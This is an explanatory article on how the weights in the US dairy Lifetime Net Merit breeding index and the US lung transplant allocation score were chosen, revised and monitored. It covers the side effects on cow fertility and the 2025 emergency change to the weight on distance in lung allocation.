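American dairy breeders have ranked cattle on a national index since 1971. The index multiplies each of an animal's predicted traits by a weight and adds the results. The animals with the highest scores become parents, and their offspring go through the same selection, so badly chosen weights can change a breed a little more with every generation. Selection mainly for milk harmed fertility in this way. The index covered two traits in 1971 and now covers 17, some of which combine several others.

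The current index, Lifetime Net Merit, is intended to maximise the profitability of dairy cows, according to *Lifetime Merit Indexes* by the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB). CDCB is an industry organisation that publishes new scores three times a year. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) introduced Net Merit in 1994 and still does most of the research behind it.

### Scoring one bull

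For each trait, geneticists predict how far an animal's offspring will differ from a baseline, currently cows of the same breed born in 2020. They multiply this prediction by an economic value, which is the extra lifetime profit from one more unit of the trait if every other trait in the index stays the same. In *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit*, the technical document for the 2025 revision, USDA gives the figures for an example Holstein bull:

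| Trait | Prediction | Value per unit | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fat | +114 lb | $5.01 | $571 |
| Protein | +70 lb | $3.33 | $233 |
| Productive life | +5.1 months | $30 | $153 |
| Body size | −1.49 points | −$57 | $85 |
| Milk volume | +2,073 lb | $0.022 | $46 |
| Cow survival | +0.9 points | $14.30 | $13 |
| Pregnancy rate | −0.1 points | $6 | −$0.60 |
| Ten other traits | | | $71 |
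| **Total** | | | **$1,171** |

The bull's average daughter should therefore earn $1,171 more over her lifetime than a baseline cow. Nearly half of this comes from milk fat. The bull also gains $85 for having small daughters, because they cost less to feed.

The economic values come from farm accounts. An extra pound of protein sells for $2.08 and takes $0.85 of feed to produce, and the average cow has 2.7 lactations, so the value is (2.08 − 0.85) × 2.7, or about $3.32. Pregnancy rate is the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day cycle. A rate one point higher means about four fewer days between calving and conception, which saves $3 per lactation at $0.75 a day. USDA moves $0.80 of the saving to a separate trait for conception rate, because pregnancy rate now depends on farmers' decisions as well as the cow's fertility. It then multiplies the remaining $2.20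 by 2.4 lactations and adds $1.20 for extra calves, which gives $6.48, rounded to $6 in the document.

### What selection for milk did

Between 1964 and 2004, the average annual yield of US Holsteins rose 79%, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg. By the end of that period, cows took about 30 days longer to conceive, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019).

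An experiment at the University of Minnesota separated the effect of breeding on fertility from the effect of changes in farming, which national figures alone cannot do. From 1964, the university kept one line of Holsteins without any selection and bred another for high yield, under the same management. In the selected line, yield rose and pregnancy rate fell, as they did nationally, while neither changed in the unselected line. Ma and colleagues conclude that management could not have been the main reason for the decline. The experiment used only one university's herd, and it doesn't show whether managing high-yielding cows differently would have protected their fertility. But since the selected line followed the national trend in both traits, the conclusion probably applies well beyond Minnesota.

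The team also compared the genomes of selected and unselected cattle and estimated that selection had affected about 40% of the Holstein genome. The affected regions contained or lay near 198 genes with known roles in fertility. Variants that raised milk yield were more likely to lower pregnancy rate in those regions than across the genome as a whole. Selection for milk had apparently also made variants that harm fertility more common. The affected regions also contained 67 immunity genes, which might help explain why the selected cows had higher veterinary bills, although the team offers this only as a hypothesis.

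Israeli data also suggest that the conflict between milk production and fertility is mainly genetic. Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, estimated a genetic correlation of −0.38 between protein yield and conception in first-lactation cows. The environmental correlation was close to zero, so cows that gave more milk for non-genetic reasons conceived about as easily as others.

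American breeders had the data to notice the problem earlier. Records of the time between calvings had existed for many years, but VanRaden (2004) explains that nobody evaluated them routinely because fertility has low heritability, meaning that genes account for little of the variation between cows. CDCB's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) gives the heritability of pregnancy rate as 2.9%. A trait with low heritability is slow to improve, but it can still decline when breeders select strongly for something else over decades. Norway had included fertility in its index since 1972.

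### The weights since 1971

The table shows each trait's share of the index. The share is the trait's economic value multiplied by its genetic standard deviation, as a percentage of the total for all traits. A minus sign means breeders select for less of the trait.

| Trait | 1971 | 1994 | 2003 | 2021 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milk volume | 52 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fat | 48 | 25 | 22 | 22 | 25 |
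| Protein | – | 43 | 33 | 17 | 11 |
| Productive life | – | 20 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Somatic cells in milk (a sign of udder infection) | – | −6 | −9 | −3 | −3 |
| Pregnancy rate | – | – | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Body size | – | – | −3 | −9 | −11 |
| Feed eaten beyond what a cow's size and yield explain | – | – | – | −12 | −14 |
| All other traits | – | – | 15 | 17 | 18 |

Milk, fat and protein made up the whole index in 1971 and 39% of it in 2025. Adding a trait reduces the share of the others. The 2003 revision added pregnancy rate and two measures of calving ease with a combined weight of 11%, taken mostly from milk volume and productive life (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003, *Changes to Evaluation System*).

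Some of the older traits had served as proxies for traits that geneticists could not yet evaluate directly. Until 2018, the weight on somatic cells included the cost of mastitis, an udder infection. That year USDA added mastitis itself and reduced the weight on somatic cells from 7% to 4%. USDA had also reduced the weight on productive life in 2017, when the index began to count deaths on the farm separately.

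The share for pregnancy rate reached 11% in 2010 and has since fallen to 3%, though two conception rates add another 3%. Pregnancy rate has even less influence on actual rankings, because predictions vary less than true genetic merit, especially for traits with little data. Its share of the emphasis is 2.1% after adjusting for this.

### Fertility after 2003

Cows became easier to get pregnant again. In Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, a CDCB geneticist reports that US Holsteins needed an average of 2.5 inseminations per conception in 2010 and 2.0 in 2020.

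The same geneticist dates the turning point to 2000, three years before pregnancy rate entered the index. The new weight would also have taken years to have much effect. Lactanet's *April 2026 Changes to the LPI Production Subindex Amid Milk Pricing Changes* (2026) notes that in Canadian herds, a breeding decision takes roughly five years or more to affect the milk a farm sells. The 1994 revision better explains the end of the decline. Farmers tend to cull cows that don't conceive, so selecting for a long productive life also favoured fertility. VanRaden suggested in 2004 that this selection had already slowed the decline, and that selecting directly for fertility could halt or reverse it.

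Better management helped too. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that observed pregnancy rates have risen more since 2000 than cows' genetic merit has, and attributes this partly to programmes that schedule insemination. It also describes a study showing that genetic differences matter when management is the same. First-lactation cows in the top quarter for predicted pregnancy rate conceived 165 days after calving, compared with 195 days for the bottom quarter. Among older cows, the figures were 140 and 176 days.

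Weller and colleagues found that cows' average genetic merit for conception rose by 2.9 percentage points between 2000, when fertility was added to Israel's index, and 2018. But the observed conception measure fell from 55.6% for cows born in 1983 to 46.5% for those born in 2018. Anyone who looked only at conception records might have concluded that the new weights had failed.

Genetic improvement in American cows is harder to judge because the official measure had a fault. Farmers choose how long to wait after calving before breeding a cow again. The formula introduced in 2003 assumed that every farm waited 50 days, but many now wait longer. If a farm waits 80 days and a cow conceives on day 130, she has taken 50 days after breeding could begin, but the old formula counted 80. It therefore attributed part of the farmer's chosen delay to the cow's genes. CDCB's *August 2026 Evaluation Changes*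 (2026) announced a new formula that estimates the wait separately for each herd and for first and later lactations.

The genetic trend in pregnancy rate looked flat or even downward under the old formula but rises under the new one, according to CDCB's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026). *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle* had already reported an improvement over 15 years, so the direction now seems fairly clear, but the size of the improvement depends on the model. CDCB's *August 2026 Evaluation Recap* (2026) reports that the average prediction for Holstein bulls rose by 1.22 points between April and August 2026, which CDCB attributes to the changed calculation.

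The review also found that predictions for young bulls were biased upward. A bull's most fertile daughters calve first, so the earliest records made him look better than he was, and his prediction fell as the other daughters' records arrived. CDCB now leaves a daughter's records out of the cow fertility traits until she is about 36 months old.

These corrections changed the fertility rankings considerably. Across the groups of bulls that CDCB compared, the correlation between old and new rankings was only 0.74 to 0.83 for pregnancy rate, but above 0.99 for the merit indexes. The old formula therefore did little harm to the choice of parents, but only because pregnancy rate has little influence on it.

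### Forecasting the side effects of new weights

Each revision now comes with a forecast of how every trait will change. USDA expects selection to raise Net Merit by 0.35 standard deviations a year. A trait that was perfectly correlated with the index would rise by 0.35 of its own standard deviations, and other traits change in proportion to their correlation:

expected yearly change = correlation with the index × standard deviation of the trait × 0.35

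For pregnancy rate, the forecast is −0.021 × 1.37 × 0.35, or about −0.01 percentage points a year. This is the change in what parents pass on, which is half their genetic merit, so the cows' own merit changes twice as fast.

| Trait | Correlation with index | Standard deviation | Yearly change | Change in cows' merit per decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fat | 0.784 | 24.88 lb | +6.8 | +137 lb |
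| Productive life | 0.650 | 1.70 months | +0.39 | +7.7 months |
| Cow survival | 0.348 | 1.62 points | +0.20 | +3.9 points |
| Cow conception rate | 0.190 | 1.63 points | +0.11 | +2.2 points |
| Pregnancy rate | −0.021 | 1.37 points | −0.01 | −0.2 points |
| Feet and legs | −0.090 | 0.53 points | −0.02 | −0.3 points |

A fall of 0.2 points in pregnancy rate adds less than one day to the time a cow takes to conceive. That time grew by an average of 7.5 days per decade from 1964 to 2004, so the new weights should hold pregnancy rate nearly steady.

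Pregnancy rate and the score for feet and legs both have positive weights, but both are forecast to decline slightly. A trait with a positive weight can still get worse if it conflicts with traits that count for more. An improvement of one standard deviation is worth about $8 for pregnancy rate and $125 for fat. CDCB's *Introducing Net Merit 2025* (2025) sensibly advises farmers to look at the expected trends instead of arguing over individual weights.

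A farmer who finds the fertility forecast unacceptable can use another official index, Grazing Merit. It is for pasture herds, which often need all their cows to calve in the same season, and it values a point of pregnancy rate at $17.30 instead of $6. Its correlation with pregnancy rate is +0.04, so selection at the same pace would raise the rate by about 0.02 points a year.

Weller and colleagues compared a similar forecast with the actual results for Israeli cows born from 2008 to 2016. The errors were in a reassuring direction, as fertility, udder health and time in the herd improved more than expected, and milk, fat and protein improved less. Natural selection may have contributed, and farmers also preferred fertile bulls. Because the team chose the strength of selection in the forecast to make the total economic gain match the real one, the comparison tested only how the gain was divided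 among the traits.

A forecast cannot include a trait that nobody evaluates. The same calculation in 1971 would have missed the harm to fertility, because the United States had no genetic evaluation of pregnancy rate until 2003. Any fault in the measurements also affects the forecast. The figure of −0.021 comes from the old pregnancy-rate formula, and a calculation with the new one might predict a small improvement.

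### Who revises the index

USDA scientists drafted the 2025 revision in summer 2024. The first public discussion was at a CDCB meeting during World Dairy Expo, a trade show, and in late October the scientists presented their work to university researchers. They changed some of the economic values in response to comments. In November, two CDCB committees, one for evaluation methods and one representing producers, reviewed the result. CDCB's board voted to accept it in December, and it took effect in April 2025. Revisions usually come every three or four years, and CDCB staff will coordinate future ones.

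To see how much a revision will disrupt breeding, USDA scores the same bulls with the old and new weights. In 2025, the correlation between the scores was 0.992 for young Holstein bulls and 0.981 for bulls that already had daughters' records. For the 1994 revision, which added productive life and udder health, it was only 0.888. If the new weights are exactly right, a correlation of 0.992 means that breeders who kept using the old index would still make about 99.2% of the possible progress. USDA values the 2025 improvement at $8 million a year nationally, assuming that every change is for the better and all breeders follow the index. A high correlation doesn't show that either set of weights is right, since both may leave out the same thing.

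The weights also depend on price forecasts, which can be wrong. The 2021 revision assumed $2.10 a pound for butterfat and $2.60 for protein. From 2021 to 2024, butterfat averaged $2.88 and protein $2.27, so the 2025 revision moved weight from protein to fat. Daughters of the bulls chosen on those weights will start producing milk around 2030, when prices may have changed again. Lactanet reports that in Canada, which has a different market, the Canadian Dairy Commission has already advised breeders to stop raising butterfat relative to protein.

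Between revisions, CDCB can correct how it measures a trait without changing the weights, as it did for fertility in August 2026. Correcting one trait can also change the predictions for others. Average predictions for cow fertility rose but those for productive life fell, because the model uses fertility to help predict how long cows will stay in the herd. CDCB is considering whether to use only direct records of productive life.

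New traits usually spend some time outside the index. In August 2026, CDCB also published its first predictions of calves' resistance to respiratory disease, and one bull had an implausible score of 22%. CDCB cited this as a reason not to add new traits to an index immediately. It is also keeping a new fertility trait, the number of days from first insemination to conception, out of the index for now so breeders can see how it performs before its likely inclusion, according to Dairy Herd Management's *The New Math of Merit* (2026).

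### Animal welfare and farm profit

Even if Net Merit predicted profit perfectly, it could still be a poor guide to what is good for cows. USDA acknowledges that society may care about animal welfare, but the index assigns it no monetary value. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021), a review of cattle, pigs, sheep and goats, argues that breeders should include welfare in their objectives. It attributes much of the past damage to animals to breeding for traits that were profitable and easy to record.

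The usual reply is that healthy cows are also profitable. The index rewards survival, resistance to six diseases and easier calving, and USDA forecasts improvement in all of these. The CDCB geneticist in Ag Proud adds that more fertile cows are healthier, need fewer hormones and face less involuntary culling. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the index still breeds for milk regardless of the effect on cows. Most of the traits added since 1994 probably help cows as well as farmers.

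But the overlap is incomplete and depends on prices. The index values a cow's survival at the money the farm would lose if she died, which is $1,350 of beef plus $75 for labour and disposal. If the price of beef halved, the value of survival would fall from $14.25 a point to $7.50, although death would be just as bad for the cow. Rapid genetic progress also reduces the value of a long life, because each new heifer is then a bigger improvement on the cow she replaces.

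Lameness is a clearer gap. Van Marle-Köster and Visser describe it as a source of pain and stress, but it is not among the six diseases in the index. The nearest trait is the score for feet and legs, which has 0.4% of the emphasis and is forecast to decline slightly.

Van Marle-Köster and Visser say that a lack of accurate records limits progress, and that physiological and behavioural aspects of welfare are hard to measure objectively. These problems are a reason to collect better data on lameness, but they don't justify counting mastitis, which farmers already record, only for what it costs them.

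Another defence is that market prices keep the index neutral, whereas a value for welfare would be somebody's opinion. But USDA already departs from market prices in one of its other indexes. Processors of drinking milk usually pay farmers nothing extra for protein, so after feed costs, protein has a negative value to those farmers. USDA adds a small premium to raise that value to zero, partly to make the index "more acceptable as a breeding goal".

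Choosing a value for welfare would still be difficult. A case of mastitis costs a farm about $98, and the disease accounts for roughly 0.5% of the index. If USDA added another $98 per case for the cow's suffering, the share would rise to about 1%, which would hardly change the ranking of bulls. A value high enough to change the ranking much would have to be many times the farm's cost, and CDCB would need to justify it, perhaps by consulting the public about its values, as the US lung allocation system does when setting weights. CDCB's account of the 2025 revision mentions scientists, industry experts and producers, but no animal welfare or consumer groups.

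## US lung allocation: weights set by consultation, simulation and monitoring

Most of the weights in the dairy index come from milk and beef prices, but there is no market price for weighing a patient's urgency against the distance a donated lung must travel. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, set its weights by asking people what they valued, simulating the consequences and monitoring the results. It has ranked lung candidates by a composite score since 9 March 2023. In November 2025, OPTN's board raised the weight on distance in an emergency vote, three days after its lung committee had advised against any change.

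### The score

Federal regulations give organ allocation several aims, including making the best use of donated organs, avoiding futile transplants, promoting access and placing organs efficiently. These aims conflict, so the score has to set how much a gain on one counts against a loss on another. A candidate can get up to 100 points.

| Component | Who gets the most points | Weight from March 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
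| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting list survival | People likely to die soon without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | People likely to live longest in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | People whose blood type rules out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Sensitisation | People whose antibodies rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | Very short or very tall people | 5 | 4.72 |
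| Age | People who joined the list before they turned 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Prior living donor | People who once donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | People at hospitals near the donor | 10 | 15 |

The ranking differs for every donor because the distances differ. The organ procurement organisation handling the donation must offer the lungs to candidates in ranked order. If a patient's hospital thinks the score is too low, it can ask a review board for more points on any component except distance.

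Each component also has a rating scale, which determines how much of the weight a candidate gets. If a candidate can expect to live d days of the next year without a transplant, the original formula for waiting list survival gives:

points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

Someone with 200 expected days gets 3.4 points, someone with 100 gets 9.7 and someone with 30 gets 18.9. Miller and Alcorn (2021) explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a briefing for OPTN's board, that the scale is curved because a lost day matters more to people with little time. One day is a quarter of the remaining chance for a person who can wait four days, but 1% for a person who can wait 100.

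Points for post-transplant outcomes rise linearly with expected days of life. The model that predicts survival is weak. Its C-statistic, roughly the chance that it correctly predicts which of two patients will live longer, is 59.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some commenters wanted a lower weight for this reason, but the committee kept the weight at 25 because it thought the expected benefit of a transplant should count as much as urgency. The committee had chosen a five-year model because a one-year model was hardly more accurate (60.6%) and could not distinguish among the 90% of patients expected to survive the first year.

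### Asking people what they valued

The old rules sorted candidates into 36 classes, largely by distance, blood type and age, before ranking the people in each class. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles (465 km) from the donor could rank below a much healthier one at 249 (461 km). Analysts calculated the weights in a single score that would most closely reproduce the old rankings for adult donors: 81% for distance, 10% for medical priority, 5% for blood type and 4% for age.

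OPTN then ran an exercise in which 196 people, including patients, clinicians and members of the public, compared the aims in pairs. The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, converts such comparisons into weights. For example, if someone considers urgency three times as important as height, and height twice as important as distance, the weights are in the ratio 6:2:1, or 67%, 22% and 11%.

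Participants wanted about a quarter of the score for survival on the waiting list, another quarter for survival after a transplant, 20% for children and 10% for efficiency. The committee adopted all four figures. Because prior living donors rarely need a lung, it gave them 5% instead of the 12% participants favoured. The participants were volunteers, so their average may not match what the public would choose. Participants from organ procurement organisations, who would have to place the lungs, gave efficiency a higher priority than others did.

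### What the simulations predicted

The committee asked the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data, to simulate ten sets of weights in two rounds. The first round included extreme options, such as a 40% weight for efficiency. Between rounds, researchers at MIT mapped how changing one weight would affect other aims. They found, for instance, that raising the weight for children beyond 20% would barely increase children's transplant rate.

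The second round compared efficiency weights of 10%, 15% and 20%. These are the results with equal weights for survival before and after a transplant:

| Predicted outcome | Old rules | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Recipients who die within two years | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| Median distance in nautical miles | 195 | 353 | 283 | 236 |
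| Lungs likely to travel by air | 81% | 79% | 73% | 69% |

Most of the predicted benefit came from abandoning the old rules, and the choice between 10% and 15% made little difference to deaths. Giving waiting list survival twice the weight of survival after transplant would have cut deaths on the list further, to 231. The committee preferred equal weights because they gave the best combined survival before and after transplant.

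The proposal drew 237 public comments in August and September 2021, and fewer than 1% of respondents opposed it. A few respondents warned of logistical problems that the score did not capture and asked OPTN to watch how long it took to place lungs. Miller and Alcorn also expected allocation to take longer, but OPTN had no data on the availability of flights. The committee left the weights unchanged and sent the proposal to the board, which approved it at its meeting on 6 December 2021.

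The predicted median distance of 353 nautical miles proved too low. According to the OPTN (2025) minutes of a committee meeting on 13 November, the median distance lungs travelled was by then about 500 nautical miles. Devices that keep lungs viable for longer may account for some of the difference.

### The blood-type correction

Type O patients can accept only type O lungs, and they compete for them with patients of every other blood type. The old rules limited this competition by offering lungs first to nearby patients with the donor's blood type. Under the new score, type O patients depended on their blood-type points to offset it.

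The original scale gave them very few. The committee had used the same curve for blood type, antibodies and height, so that equally hard-to-match patients would get equal points. If x is the share of donors a candidate cannot accept, the curve is:

points = 5 × (100^x − 1) / 99

Type O patients can accept about half of all donors, so they got only about 0.45 of the 5 points for blood type. This component had a weight of 5%, but in practice it could hardly move anyone up the list. The simulations had nonetheless predicted more transplants and fewer deaths for type O patients.

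On 27 September 2023, OPTN replaced the blood type scale but kept its weight. Type O patients now got all 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. OPTN reported in *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, a summary of its findings, that type O transplant rates rose after the correction. It also found that waiting list mortality had fallen since the score's introduction, that survival six months after a transplant was unchanged, and that outcomes showed no noticeable trends by hospital size or geography. Fewer than ten prior living donors had joined the list, and all received transplants.

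Later results were mixed for type O. The OPTN (2025) minutes of 14 October compare the two years after the correction with the two years before the score. Waiting list mortality fell significantly for types O and B, and every blood type had more transplants and shorter waits. But the other types gained more than type O, so the gap widened. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, likewise found higher transplant rates and lower mortality overall, but type O and highly sensitised patients were still at a disadvantage.

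The committee wanted to adjust the blood-type points again. It had seen simulations of weights from 0% to 50%, with 15 runs for each policy. Higher weights narrowed the gaps without noticeably changing total deaths or travel distance.

### Lungs allocated out of order

By then, the board was more concerned that procurement organisations were bypassing the ranking. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that these organisations allocated about 15% of lungs out of sequence in 2024 and that the practice had grown since the score was introduced. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also found that the practice was increasing, and that it tended to send medically complex lungs to less urgent patients.

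Following the list can be slow. The first candidate's hospital has an hour to respond and each later candidate adds 30 minutes, so reaching the twentieth takes about 11 hours. The top 25 candidates used to come from about 8 transplant programmes, but under the new score they came from about 15 (OPTN, 2025, minutes of 30 October). HRSA suggested that procurement organisations might be turning to programmes they expected to accept.

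This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Out-of-sequence allocation happened mostly near the top of the list, before anyone had worked through many candidates, and a few procurement organisations were responsible for most of it. One organisation's representative said it had allocated five lungs out of sequence that year, four because the family or hospital had run out of time and one because a programme declined late. But HRSA said compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation more than in the West. This regional pattern supports the explanation better than the national timing alone, though it doesn't rule out other regional causes.

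The departures made it harder to tell whether the weights worked, because patients' outcomes depended on both the score and the decisions to bypass it. Type O patients received 87% of type O donors' lungs when procurement organisations followed the list and 78% when they did not. If organisations allocated 15% of these lungs out of sequence, type O patients would receive about 85.7% overall, and perfect compliance would raise that share by only 1.3 percentage points. The departures would therefore explain little of the type O disadvantage, assuming that type O patients would also have received 87% of the lungs allocated out of sequence had organisations followed the list.

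HRSA said the simulations assumed that everyone followed the ranking. A presenter replied that the model had learned from past allocations without distinguishing those that followed the ranking from those that did not, so it already reflected some effects of non-compliance. However, it could not predict how a new score would change compliance, which the board most needed to know.

### The emergency revision

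On 16 October 2025, the board told the committee to deal with logistics and compliance before blood type. Two weeks later, the committee said it would oppose any change to the score that was likely to increase deaths on the waiting list. It preferred to speed up offers, bring in efficiency measures the board had already approved, and investigate the procurement organisations that most often bypassed the list. The board asked for a policy proposal by 20 November.

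The committee reviewed simulations of three new distance scales on 17 November. The OPTN (2025) minutes show that twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged while monitoring continued, and they record no votes for any of the new scales. Nine members then chose the second scale, with an efficiency weight of 15%, as a fallback, and three abstained. The board adopted that fallback on 20 November.

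OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) describes a change that raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and multiplied every other weight by 85/90. A single distance scale replaced separate scales for travel costs and other benefits of proximity. The resolution required public comment within six months of the effective date and set the amendment to expire after twelve months unless the board adopted, amended or replaced it.

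In February 2026, OPTN told its executive committee that implementation was still pending (OPTN, 2026). The new score took effect on 7 May, more than five months after the emergency vote.

### How two candidates changed places

Beyond 90 nautical miles, the two old distance scales together gave this many points at distance d:

4.683 − 0.000904d + 4.375 / (1 + e^(0.0025(d − 1500)))

Between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, the new scale gives 12.75 − 0.015(d − 400). It changes little between 100 and 400 nautical miles, then drops steeply.

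| Distance in nautical miles | Old points | New points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8.84 | 13.20 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.75 |
| 700 | 7.90 | 8.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 3.75 |

Suppose candidate A is 1,000 nautical miles from the donor and has 52 points from the other components, while candidate B is 100 nautical miles away and has 48.

| | A's other points | A's distance points | A's total | B's other points | B's distance points | B's total |
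| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old score | 52.0 | 7.18 | **59.2** | 48.0 | 8.84 | **56.8** |
| New score | 49.1 | 3.75 | **52.9** | 45.3 | 13.20 | **58.5** |

A used to get the offer first, and now B does. The new rating scale would have reversed their order even at the old 10% weight, with B leading by 56.8 to 54.5. Raising the weight to 15% but keeping the old scales would have left A ahead by 59.9 to 58.6. As with blood type, the rating scale mattered more than the published weight. To outrank B from 1,000 nautical miles away, A once needed a lead of 1.7 points on the other components and now needs a lead of 10 points, measured on the old scale.

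After the change, a more distant patient must have fewer expected days of life without a transplant to outrank a nearer one. If a patient 400 nautical miles away is expected to live 200 days of the next year without a transplant, an otherwise identical patient 1,000 nautical miles away used to rank higher with fewer than about 172 expected days, but now ranks higher only with fewer than about 70. Two patients at the same hospital keep their order, because all their other points shrink by the same factor.

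### Reasons and objections

HRSA argued mainly on legal grounds, telling the committee that the change was meant to bring allocation into line with the National Organ Transplant Act and that OPTN's legal costs were rising as its liability grew. By HRSA's count, out-of-sequence allocation across all organs had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list. The agency wanted allocation to be orderly rather than arbitrary, and argued that OPTN could quickly adjust the new score if problems appeared.

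This point has some merit. Carefully chosen weights can't protect patients if procurement organisations ignore the ranking, and a patient who is passed over has a legitimate complaint even if average outcomes are good.

The evidence that this revision would improve compliance was thin. In simulations, it cut the median distance by about 100 nautical miles but reduced the number of programmes among the top 25 candidates only from 16 to 14. Even if the earlier rise from 8 to 15 had caused the departures, the revision would undo only a small part of it. OPTN says the change will not completely solve the problem. Out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had fallen in September 2025, before any change to the score, and some committee members wanted another three to six months of data.

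In the simulation, deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error, and transplant rates fell slightly for children and possibly for the shortest patients. An SRTR representative warned that such disadvantages can multiply for some patients, such as a short woman with type O blood. The committee's vice chair worried that a steeper distance scale could move allocation back towards the old system of circles around the donor hospital. The sharp drop after 400 nautical miles does have some of that effect.

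Critics also objected to the process. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, complained that the board had overridden its experts and skipped the usual public comment before a major change. The foundation reports that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation criticised the lack of evidence and the use of the emergency procedure. The 2021 consultation took about two months, so OPTN had time to hold one between the vote and the effective date, which strengthens the critics' case.

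Many comments submitted in May and June 2026 came from patients and relatives who wanted the old weights back. The American Society of Transplantation, commenting on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, supported the aim of reducing out-of-sequence allocation but said OPTN had provided little information on the extent to which the score had caused it.

A study of 3,917 adult candidates at 61 transplant centres found that fewer donor lungs were effectively available to patients in the West than in parts of the Midwest and South, according to the trade publication RT Magazine. A steeper distance scale could widen that difference by tying patients more closely to nearby donors.

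### Monitoring by subgroup

OPTN plans to give the committee selected figures every month and a detailed report every three months. The plan covers deaths and removals from the list, transplant rates, travel distance, unused lungs and out-of-sequence allocation. OPTN will break most of these down by characteristics such as blood type, height, sensitisation, diagnosis and region, and several by how isolated a transplant centre is. Averages could otherwise hide harm to a small group, such as children or very short patients.

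The plan also separates five periods, including one from 5 August 2025 to 6 May 2026, when the score had not yet changed but procurement organisations knew that out-of-sequence allocation was under scrutiny. This is sensible because comparing the new score only with 2024 would attribute to it any improvement that began in 2025.

HRSA told the committee that useful data would be available after about two months, but SRTR replied that deaths on the waiting list are too rare to show a statistically significant change so soon. For example, the 2021 simulations predicted 260 deaths with a 10% weight and 269 with 15%, but a count of that size typically varies by about 16 through chance alone. Patients might also survive the longer wait but reach surgery in worse condition, which the death count would not show.

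The American Society of Transplantation asked OPTN to define in advance which results would trigger a review. The published plan lists what OPTN will measure but sets no thresholds for a review. The amendment does, however, have an expiry clause. Counting from 7 May 2026, the amendment will lapse in May 2027 unless the board votes to keep, change or replace it.
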